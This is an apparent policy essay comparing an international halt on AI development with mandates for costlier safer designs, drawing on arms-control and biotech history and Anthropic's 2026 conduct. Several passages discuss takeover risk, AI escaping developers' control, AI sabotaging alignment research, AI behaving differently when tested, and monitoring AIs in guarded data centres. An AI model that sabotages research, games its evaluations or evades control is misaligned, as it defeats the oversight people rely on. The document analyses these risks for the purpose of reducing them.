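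Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a violation in any month. If breakout takes two months under the mandate, they have a 19% chance of catching the violation in time, less than the 27% needed to deter it. If breakout takes a year under the halt, they have a 72% chance, more than the 67% needed. The state would then break the mandate and keep the halt, even though it has more to gain by breaking the halt. If breakout from the mandate took three months, inspectors would have just enough time to deter the violation.

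Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar effect in a formal model of a pause agreement between the United States and China. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. In the main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Doubling the price of monitoring in the main example rules out the agreement from the start.

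In Gan's model, giving both sides something valuable can also help. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time, and cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9. If each country does safety research that the other can verify, cooperating becomes more valuable and cheating less attractive, which extends the limit to month 25.5. A design mandate would offer both countries more than safety research. But it would also let them improve their AI, which could shorten the time needed for a secret advance faster than it strengthened their reasons to cooperate.

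A short breakout time does help stability in one way, because the first state to return to building agents would get only a few days' head start if every state could do so within days. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states may gain less from defecting first under an agreement that relies only on verification, even though they could leave it suddenly. It warns that such agreements would become dangerous if states believed a short head start could be decisive. With nearly instant verification, a state would have to complete its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

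### When a mandate costs as much as a halt

A design mandate loses its political advantage if hardly anyone can build a useful product under it. Companies would fight a law that demands a safety proof nobody can yet supply as hard as they would fight a ban. If the law's political difficulty rose from 30 to 60 and the difficulty of verification stayed at 25, *M* would be 85, above the 70 needed for a halt.

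The mandate can lose its advantage even if it is less unpopular than a halt. With the original verification costs, *M* reaches 70 once the mandate's political cost reaches 45. A design that left companies a modest business could therefore be harder to impose than a halt.

Some halts are also milder than others. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could train a new model with that much computation, but people could keep using existing AI. The drug maker might keep its agent under this halt but lose it under a mandate for non-agentic systems, unless the mandate exempted agents already in use. Many customers could prefer the halt for the first year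 or two, but the mandate would become more attractive as the permitted systems improved.

A later halt would leave even more on the market. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If waiting until 2035 lowered the political cost of a halt from 60 to 40, *H* would fall to 50, below the mandate's 55.

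States might find that halt easier to accept but harder to maintain. They would have far more capable AI and far more chips than they have today, and the pause would have to last 60 months. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for less than a third of that time, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it only to month 31.8.

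## The reply that a halt needs a safer design to end it

A halt prevents a disaster only while the halt lasts. This counts against premise 3 of the objection, which was that a halt would remove the danger at least as well as a safer design would. If a treaty collapses after 12 years and companies go back to racing with their old methods, the treaty has delayed the disaster by 12 years. It can do more than that only if somebody spends those years finding a safer way to build AI.

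The objection treats a halt and a costly safety design as substitutes, meaning that having one reduces the need for the other. Defenders of the design can answer that they are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. The halt gives researchers time to finish the design, and states that want to end the halt then have a safer kind of AI to allow.

Suppose states have forbidden any model more advanced than today's. Ten years later, the drug maker is still using the same AI and wants a better one. If a tested non-agentic system is ready, states can let companies sell it while still forbidding more advanced agents. Otherwise, they can only extend the halt or let everyone go back to building agents.

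### A halt that might collapse

Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, so it lasts about 20 years on average. When it collapses, companies race, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If states never find a replacement for the halt, it will eventually collapse, and the chance of disaster is still 50%.

Now suppose researchers finish a safer design after ten years. The halt has about a 60% chance of lasting that long. If it does, states replace it with a rule requiring the design, which leaves a 5% chance of disaster. If the halt ends sooner, the chance of disaster is 50%. The total chance of disaster is therefore 60% × 5% + 40% × 50%, or about 23%.

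| | No design | Design ready in year 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No coordination | 50% | 50% |
| Halt | 50% | 23% |

In this example, neither the halt nor the design lowers the eventual risk by itself. (The halt does delay the disaster, which is worth a good deal to everyone alive in the meantime.)

The example favors the design by assuming that the rule requiring it never collapses. If the rule did collapse, the race would start again. With a 1% chance of collapsing each year, the rule would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 8% for the halt. That would be a big improvement, but it depends on states having less reason to break the rule than to break a halt, and the shorter breakout time under the rule could cancel the advantage.

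Even a durable mandate would probably have to lead to something else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes both a global pause and a focus on tool AI as way-stations. He thinks either would be hard to sustain permanently, and that permanently giving up the main benefits of superintelligence could be catastrophic in itself. A costly design may therefore be most useful for giving researchers more time to find a competitive method that needs no enforcement.

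### How long a halt could last

Few advocates of a halt count on states keeping it up forever, which would remove the need for a safer design to end it. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades, but concede that this may not be practical. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

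Arms control gives a rough idea of how long such agreements survive. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown, points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The essay concludes that states should get what they want from a slowdown within a decade or two.

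A halt on AI also gets harder to enforce as researchers learn to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the limit in their treaty, in a little over six years. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

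Carlsmith doubts that states could keep verifying such restrictions on each other for decades, because research on algorithms does not need conspicuous data centers. He calculates that at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a rogue project with 1% of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. He still expects that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and possibly much longer.

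The AI Futures Project is less worried about secret projects. It estimates that states could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a government using the chips that stayed hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On either estimate, states should plan for the halt to end.

### How biologists ended a moratorium

Biologists faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some feared the bacteria might escape and make people ill. In April 1974 a small group of scientists, including the biochemist Paul Berg, agreed to ask researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

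In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, one of their main aims was to consider whether to lift the moratorium and on what conditions. They concluded, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines. As Time reports, they kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and asked for safety levels to suit the others. They also wanted "biological containment", which meant working with strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that biologists still had to create, ones so disabled that they would die almost at once outside the laboratory.

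A committee of the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, then worked out the details. In May 1975 it reviewed a plan to pay for the construction and testing of safer bacteria. In July 1976 the institutes issued guidelines that set levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and biological containment (EK1 to EK3) for each type of experiment. A biologist who wanted to do a risky experiment could now look up what sort of laboratory and bacterium would make it acceptable.

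In effect, the guidelines replaced a halt with a design mandate. The disabled bacteria helped because scientists could accept them without first agreeing on how dangerous the experiments were. Someone who thought bacteria were quite likely to escape could still approve of an experiment if any that escaped would die.

AI developers would find this hard to copy. The biologists were weakening an organism they already knew well, and they could test the result by seeing whether it survived. A capable AI system, unlike a bacterium, might behave differently because it is being tested. Commercial pressure was also only beginning when the biologists did their work. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, was founded in 1976. A halt on AI would hold back some of the largest companies in the world.

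The danger also came to look smaller than biologists had feared. According to the National Library of Medicine, Roy Curtiss, a member of the committee, first supported the moratorium but later came to regard experiments with the standard laboratory strain, K-12, as harmless, and called for easing the containment rules for it. So the moratorium might have ended before long even without the disabled bacteria. A halt on AI could end the same way if researchers found alignment easier than they had thought. But states would be taking a large gamble if they began a halt with no other plan for ending it.

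### Whether an alternative makes restraint more likely

A safer design might also make states more willing to halt, because they could see how development would resume. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan for restraint if it doesn't seriously provide for approving new systems or allowing harmless ones. He adds that this is not obvious, since a demand to shut everything down is simpler and may suit more of the people who want restraint.

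The usual historical example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, says it is simply wrong to believe, as many people do, that governments could agree to the treaty because industry already had substitutes. *Lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post that collects both sides of the dispute, quotes him as saying that the crucial advances all came after governments had decided to cut CFCs by half, and that firms made the effort because of the threat of these cuts.

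The record before 1987 partly supports him. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* describes two American studies from 1979 of how far the country could cut its use of CFCs at any price. One put the limit at 25% and the other at 50%. According to Grist (2011), the alternatives known before the treaty all had problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and were thought to need ten years of research. After the treaty, experts from companies that used CFCs joined a panel to look for replacements, largely because their employers now needed help to comply. The panel repeatedly found that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and within 15 years the use of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by 95%.

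Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, thinks Parson overstates his case. He notes that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. *Lost in ozone again* also quotes an anonymous lawyer who lobbied for the car-parts trade in 1987. The lawyer recalls that before the US Senate voted on the treaty, the industry knew that substitutes existed but would cost more and probably work slightly less well in car air conditioners. The lawyer believes the Senate would never have approved the treaty unanimously without them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) similarly argues that DuPont's interest in new and more profitable chemicals helped shape the treaty.

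The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. A company can hold a patent on a chemical process for years without building a factory that uses it, and DuPont had little reason to build one while it could go on selling CFCs. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, says the company suspended its research into alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected regulation soon. DuPont did not announce that it would phase out CFCs until March 1988, according to the business school INSEAD's summary of its own case study. Partly developed substitutes probably helped governments to accept a 50% cut, and the cut then gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

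If AI follows the same pattern, defenders of costly designs need a credible candidate before negotiations begin, but not a finished product. Scientist AI, though unfinished, may be at about that stage. But it would be a less welcome substitute than the replacements for CFCs, because a drug maker that gives up its agent has to find chemists to do the agent's work, whereas a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold.

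A promising design could also make a halt less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Good results from research on a safer design would strengthen his argument against pausing, even if no company used the design.

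### What proposals require before development resumes

Most current proposals for a halt set conditions for ending it, and a safer design could help meet them. The Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people will develop it safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list. They would want alignment researchers to have solved related problems for years and to agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to do the development.

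A bill in the US Congress sets a much easier condition for ending a pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause could end without any advance in safety research. But if the agency's rules were strict and nobody had a method that satisfied them, development would in effect remain halted after the pause ended.

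In the AI Futures Project's plan, AI systems spend the pause working on alignment. In the best case, according to *Introducing Plan A*, they replace current AI with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about. This would be a form of guaranteed safe AI, and it would arrive just in time to end the pause.

Carlsmith warns against making the conditions too strict, because waiting is also dangerous. He puts the chance that something other than AI permanently ruins humanity's future at roughly 0.1% a year, and an average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. So he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive now.

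By this test, the case for continuing a halt depends on how fast safety research is progressing. If another year would cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 18%, states should wait. If researchers were stuck and the year would cut it only to 19.95%, the harm from waiting would outweigh the benefit, even though the risk would still be very high. People who want a long halt therefore have a strong reason to want productive safety research too.

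Carlsmith would also prefer a series of approvals to a single pause. Each more advanced system would have to meet a safety standard before its developers could go on to the next. This would be difficult between rival states, because Chinese inspectors might have to learn how an American system works to judge whether it is safe, and they could pass what they learned to a secret project at home. If researchers had developed and published the basic design before the halt, the inspectors would have fewer secrets to learn.

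Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to end a halt in another way, by using the time to enhance human intelligence and leaving alignment to the enhanced people. He expects most versions of this to take more than a decade. The enhanced researchers would probably still have to come up with a safe design, so the proposal mainly changes who does that work.

### Whether the research could wait for the halt

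Someone could accept all this and still see no need to work on costly designs now, because once a halt began, governments and companies could move money and researchers from building more powerful AI to making it safe. Biologists asked for their disabled bacteria only after stopping the experiments, and industry finished its substitutes for CFCs only after the treaty.

The faster the work would go during the halt, the less an early start helps. In the example above, a design ready in year 10 brought the chance of disaster down to about 23%. A head start that let researchers finish five years sooner would lower it to about 15%, while finishing in year 20 would raise it to about 34%. But if extra money and staff during the halt let researchers do five years' work in one, starting five years early would save only one year, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 23% to 22%.

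Extra staff help most with tasks that people can do at the same time. A hundred teams can test a hundred versions of a filter at once. But suppose researchers train a small non-agentic system, discover that it has begun to pursue goals, change the training method, and try again with a larger system. Each round depends on the last, so if there are ten rounds and each takes a year, doubling the staff may save very little time.

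The terms of the halt could slow the work further. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban large training runs and have inspectors check that medium-sized ones used only approved methods and no novel ones. Scientist AI is a new method, so states would probably have to make an exception for it. Researchers who had already tested it on large models would have better evidence for an exception, and less left to do if they did not get one.

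The one pause that a leading company has announced was long enough to improve its security, but far too short to develop a new kind of AI. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

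Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers, even with help from AI systems, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, and if Carlsmith is right that a halt may last only a few years, research that began when the halt did could easily finish too late.

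AI systems could change this calculation. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which they do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. A thousand people who spent the five years before the halt on safer designs would contribute 5,000 researcher-years. Carlsmith also thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow for the harder versions of the problem, and that a halt should make room for AI systems to do the work.

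But people would need to be able to trust the results. Scher and colleagues argue that early AGI systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. An AI that did not share its developers' aims might also sabotage the research. The AI Futures Project would deal with this by keeping the systems in heavily guarded data centres and having other AIs monitor everything they did. A costly design, such as a non-agentic system, might be another answer. It would do the research more slowly than an agent, but nobody would be racing during a halt, and a system without goals would have no reason to sabotage its successor.

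How much AI can help also depends on when the halt comes. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. People would then have to do more of the work themselves, so an early start would be more valuable. In the AI Futures Project's later pause, people could use far more capable AI.

Work done too early can also target the wrong kind of AI, as happened to some extent with comprehensive AI services when foundation models arrived. Detailed engineering for today's models runs the greatest risk of this, and it is also the work that extra money or AI systems could most easily speed up later. The case for starting now is stronger for the long series of experiments needed to find out whether a system trained only to predict stays free of goals as it gets larger.

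## The reply that some safety costs can be paid without broad coordination

Premise 1 of the objection was that developers will not use a costly design without coordination. That is plausible for a company level with its rivals, but a company that is ahead can accept some delay and still release first. It can also use the design for only part of its work, or as a check on the ordinary systems it still sells. If companies do any of this, research into costly designs could reduce the danger even if states never sign a treaty.

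### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its only serious rival, and both normally progress at the same speed. The company adopts a safer design that slows its development by 20%, so each month it makes 0.8 months' worth of ordinary progress. The rival gains 0.2 months on it every month and catches up after 30 months. If the design instead slows development by a factor of three, the rival gains two thirds of a month every month and catches up after nine months.

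In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months if the design reduces the company's speed to a fraction *r* of normal:

| Lead at the start | Time ahead if 20% slower | Time ahead if three times slower |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | 45 months | 13.5 months |

Safety depends on how much development the company can do with the safer design before the rival passes it. With its six-month lead, the company can make 24 months' worth of normal progress if the design runs at 80% of normal speed, but only three months' worth at a third of normal speed. If dangerous AI is a year of normal progress away, the company reaches it in 15 months with the faster design, three months before the rival. With the slower design, the company would need three years, and the rival would get there first, in 18 months.

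The company could save the slower design for the end. If it used ordinary methods for nine months and the design for the last three months' worth of progress, it would reach dangerous AI in month 18, level with the rival. This approach works for precautions a company can add late, such as extra testing. It works less well for Scientist AI, which has to be trained differently from the start, because nine months of ordinary methods would already have produced an agent.

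Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that they are usually much closer to each other. But careful companies can pool their leads. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander describes a mutual pause among them that lasts as long as their joint lead over the first company that would not join. If the leader is one month ahead of the second company, and the second is five months ahead of the third, the leader can pause for one month on its own, or for six if the second company also slows down. This is still coordination, but it may be possible between two companies even when it would not be among fifty states.

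The calculation also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that mostly copies the leader will slow down when the leader does, so the lead lasts longer. But a rival that steals the leader's current model eliminates the lead immediately.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is to prevent AI systems from taking over. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes five situations, the last of which he calls Plan E:

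| Plan | Political will | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years, with heavy investment and slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Only a small team inside the company is committed | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | Almost nothing |

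Plans C and D both aim for a handoff, in which people turn over further AI research, including safety research, to AI systems they have some reason to trust. Under Plan E, the main task is to create more political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. But he concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, and stresses how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Working on a safer plan can reduce the overall risk by less, because the plan may be unlikely to happen and may leave less risk to remove. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, while Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and a 40% risk of takeover if it does. Halving the risk under Plan A, from 7% to 3.5%, would lower the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points. Cutting the risk under Plan D from 40% to 38% would lower it by 0.8 points.

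This directly challenges the view that safety research matters mainly where states cooperate, but it supports costly designs less strongly than safety research in general. With a lead of two to nine months, a company using a design that is three times slower could do only one to four and a half months' worth of ordinary development before its rivals passed it. The team in Plan D could not choose the company's design, though it might use a slow, safe system for its own research.

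Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since drafted a more detailed version of Plan C. According to the summary in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose leaders are willing to slow down for several months. The company would keep improving its AI until it could automate AI research and safety research, and then pause. Pausing later would let the AI do more safety work per month. The company would use most of its lead for this pause and keep some for the AI systems that take over the work.

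Even so, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan. One difficulty is getting competitors to adopt the leader's safety method after the leader has succeeded. If the method adds little burden, the leader can share it and they will use it. If it adds a large burden, competitors who are racing hard will refuse it, and their AI will probably escape their control. The leader would then have to outrun them while still carrying that burden, stop them by sabotage, or persuade governments to restrain them.

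A company with a lead can adopt a costly safety design on its own, but that protects people only from that company's AI. The company will still need coordination, though later than premise 1 suggests, unless it uses the time to find a competitive safety method or to stop the other companies by itself.

A company also needs a lead before it can use one for safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan would have careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can. He argues that in practice this is the same as the plan of people who just want their side to win. Suppose a careful company lengthens its lead from three months to six by racing, but brings dangerous AI a year closer for everyone. It gains three months for safety work at the end but loses twelve months before that. Alexander could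 reply that the last three months are worth more because very advanced AI would be doing the research, but this only works if people can trust the AI's work. Buterin's objection is weaker against a company that is already ahead and only has to decide how to use its lead.

### Using the design for part of the work

A company can give up less by using the safer design only where an ordinary system would be most dangerous. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* describes a hypothetical AI company, Magma, that trains some deliberately limited systems alongside its most capable ones. Some of the limited systems do not plan many steps ahead, and others learn from people's approval of their plans and rarely or never from how the plans turn out. These systems are less useful than Magma's best ones but also less dangerous.

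For instance, a company might go on selling agents to the drug maker but use only non-agentic systems to help design its next model. If the design work is a tenth of the company's total and takes three times as long this way, 100 days of work would take 120. A six-month lead would then last 36 months, compared with nine if the company used non-agentic systems for everything. But the most dangerous work may be much more than a tenth of the total. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research that keeps leading companies ahead.

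Anthropic has adopted a mild restriction of this kind. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this restriction grossly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likens the restriction to slowing down to 85.

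Estimates of the effect mostly support Häggström. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if the company followed the rule throughout the period of fastest progress.

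These figures are more encouraging for partial use of a safer design. The waiting period is meant to slow AI down, so a small delay counts against it, whereas a company adopting a safer design wants to lose as little time as possible. Here a company can keep its newest model away from its most sensitive work and lose only weeks. However, the delay is this short only because the company does that work with its previous agent. If it had to use a non-agentic system, it might lose far more time.

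A costly system can also check the actions of ordinary ones, as Bengio's group proposes for Scientist AI. If the checker uses as much computing as the agent, checking every action doubles the computing bill, but checking only the riskiest 5% adds 5%, provided the company can identify those actions cheaply.

Many companies could afford the checker without a lead over competitors or a treaty. But that makes it a competitive method, and premise 1 is consistent with developers using those. The example does show that research into a costly design can produce something cheap along the way. The checker also protects less than the full design would, because the company still has an agent that may pursue its own goals, and the checker has to catch it every time it does.

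### Anthropic's conduct in 2026

Anthropic is a good test of the reply because it is a leading AI company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing AI's risks can keep up.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement criticising the company were still citing that decision in November. The decision supports premise 1, since a company that took the dangers seriously was no longer willing to promise to stop alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the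 tools for slowing down together.

Then in November Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had new shareholders to satisfy. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would be half of it.

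Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

The effect on AI progress is easier to estimate. Lifland's median estimate is a delay of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. This delay is separate from the company's loss. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and lose customers, while delaying dangerous AI by only a few days.

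The February decision and the November delay are consistent if Anthropic is willing to give up part of its lead but not all of it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why that could be rational. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it stays in front, and 60% if a rival takes over, then stopping for good would double the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 40%, but a delay that leaves the company in front would not.

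Companies could probably go further than six weeks on the same reasoning. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, recommends pauses that end if no other company follows. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he suggests moving staff to alignment and products during the pause, so the company would still have something to sell. He also points out that promising to pause only if others do has a weakness, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they had, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

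Amodei believes that safety practices can also offset some of the disadvantage they create. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals that copy it take on the same burden, so it no longer puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. This is plausible for outside evaluators or better security, but less plausible for giving up agents, because a rival that kept them could gain more in customers than it lost in recruits.

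### Why a delay is only indirect evidence

A company that delays one training run has not shown that it would adopt a costly design. A six-week delay shortens its lead by six weeks once, while a design that slowed development by 20% would shorten it by six weeks every 30 weeks for as long as the company used it. Anthropic also kept selling agents during the delay, which it could not do if it adopted a non-agentic design. It had a commercial reason to protect its weights too, since a rival that stole them would gain much of what Anthropic had spent years developing.

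A company that refuses to pause might still accept a slower design. Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause include the benefits of AI and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. A design that is 20% slower would still deliver many of those benefits, and a company with a six-month lead could use it for two and a half years before a rival caught up. The February decision is therefore weak evidence against adoption, just as the November delay is weak evidence for it. It would be much stronger evidence against premise 1 if a leading company replaced a popular agent with a safer but less capable system while its rivals kept selling their own agents.

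## Whether prescribing a method has in fact been easier than stopping

Premise 2 of the objection was that states able to impose a safer design could halt development instead. If that holds for dangerous technologies in general, states that agreed on how to do something should usually have been able to agree to stop doing it. Only a few cases can test this, and none closely resembles AI. The biologists of the 1970s stopped first and agreed on safer methods afterwards, but only a few laboratories did such work. Nuclear tests, oil tankers and nuclear power stations are more useful comparisons because powerful governments or industries had a lot to lose.

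### The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, they could still test underground, provided that no radioactive debris spread beyond their own territory. The treaty restricted how they tested but did not limit the number of tests.

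The negotiators first concentrated on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) Signed*, but underground tests were hard to detect. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that President Kennedy's advisers feared the Soviet Union was already testing underground in secret. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave up his demand for a ban on underground tests. The two sides then reached an agreement in only 12 days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*.

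In 1963 the three governments could coordinate well enough to prescribe a method but not well enough to stop, which puts them above *M* and below *H* in the threshold model. This is evidence against premise 2.

However, the thresholds were far apart partly because the tests that the 1963 treaty allowed were also the hardest for inspectors to detect, which made a full ban harder to verify than a partial one. The reverse may be true of AI, since it is probably easier to detect a large training run than to tell whether a system is an agent. Negotiators who followed the 1963 example and banned whatever they could detect might end up banning large training runs.

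The three governments also gave up very little. The table combines country totals from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* with the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. "Open" tests are those in the atmosphere or under water.

| Countries | Open, to end of 1963 | Open, later | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
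| US, Soviet Union, Britain | 455 | 0 | 136 | 1,199 |
| France, China | 4 | 69 | 5 | 177 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The three original parties to the treaty carried out no more open tests but went on to hold almost 1,200 underground. All countries together held 550 tests up to the end of 1962, or about 31 a year, then 50 in 1963 and about 49 a year from 1964 to 1992. The Arms Control Association says the overwhelming majority of all tests served to develop weapons or study their effects, so the treaty did not stop the arms race.

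The treaty did require the Soviet Union to change how it tested. It had tried only two underground tests before the treaty, while the United States had carried out 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 underground. Soviet tests fell from 79 in 1962 to nine in 1964, and never again exceeded 31 in a year. But underground testing gave both countries most of what they wanted, so it was closer to a competitive method than to a costly design. A mandate for non-agentic systems, by contrast, would stop companies from selling the product that many of their customers want most.

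The nearest equivalent in AI might be a rule that companies can use their most dangerous models only inside their own laboratories. The public would see fewer accidents, and the companies might accept the rule readily because they could still use those models to develop better ones.

### The full ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force, because 44 specific countries must all ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

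The United States ratified the partial test ban treaty within two months of signing it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty, after Republican opponents argued that it would make modernising American weapons harder and that other countries would cheat without being caught. These objections correspond to the two costs in the threshold model, political and verification, and both were higher for the full ban on nuclear tests.

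Yet the full ban on nuclear tests has achieved much more. The three countries that never signed it have carried out all ten tests since it opened for signature. *30 years later* (2026), by the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, describes the treaty as functioning even though it has no legal force, because every signatory complies with it.

The treaty may be only part of the reason testing stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. By then the Cold War was over and the two countries had carried out more than 1,700 tests. The United States was also learning to maintain its warheads using computer simulations. A ban therefore required both countries to give up much less in 1996 than it would have in 1963. States might similarly find it easier to halt AI development once they have most of the AI they want, which is one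 argument for the AI Futures Project's late pause.

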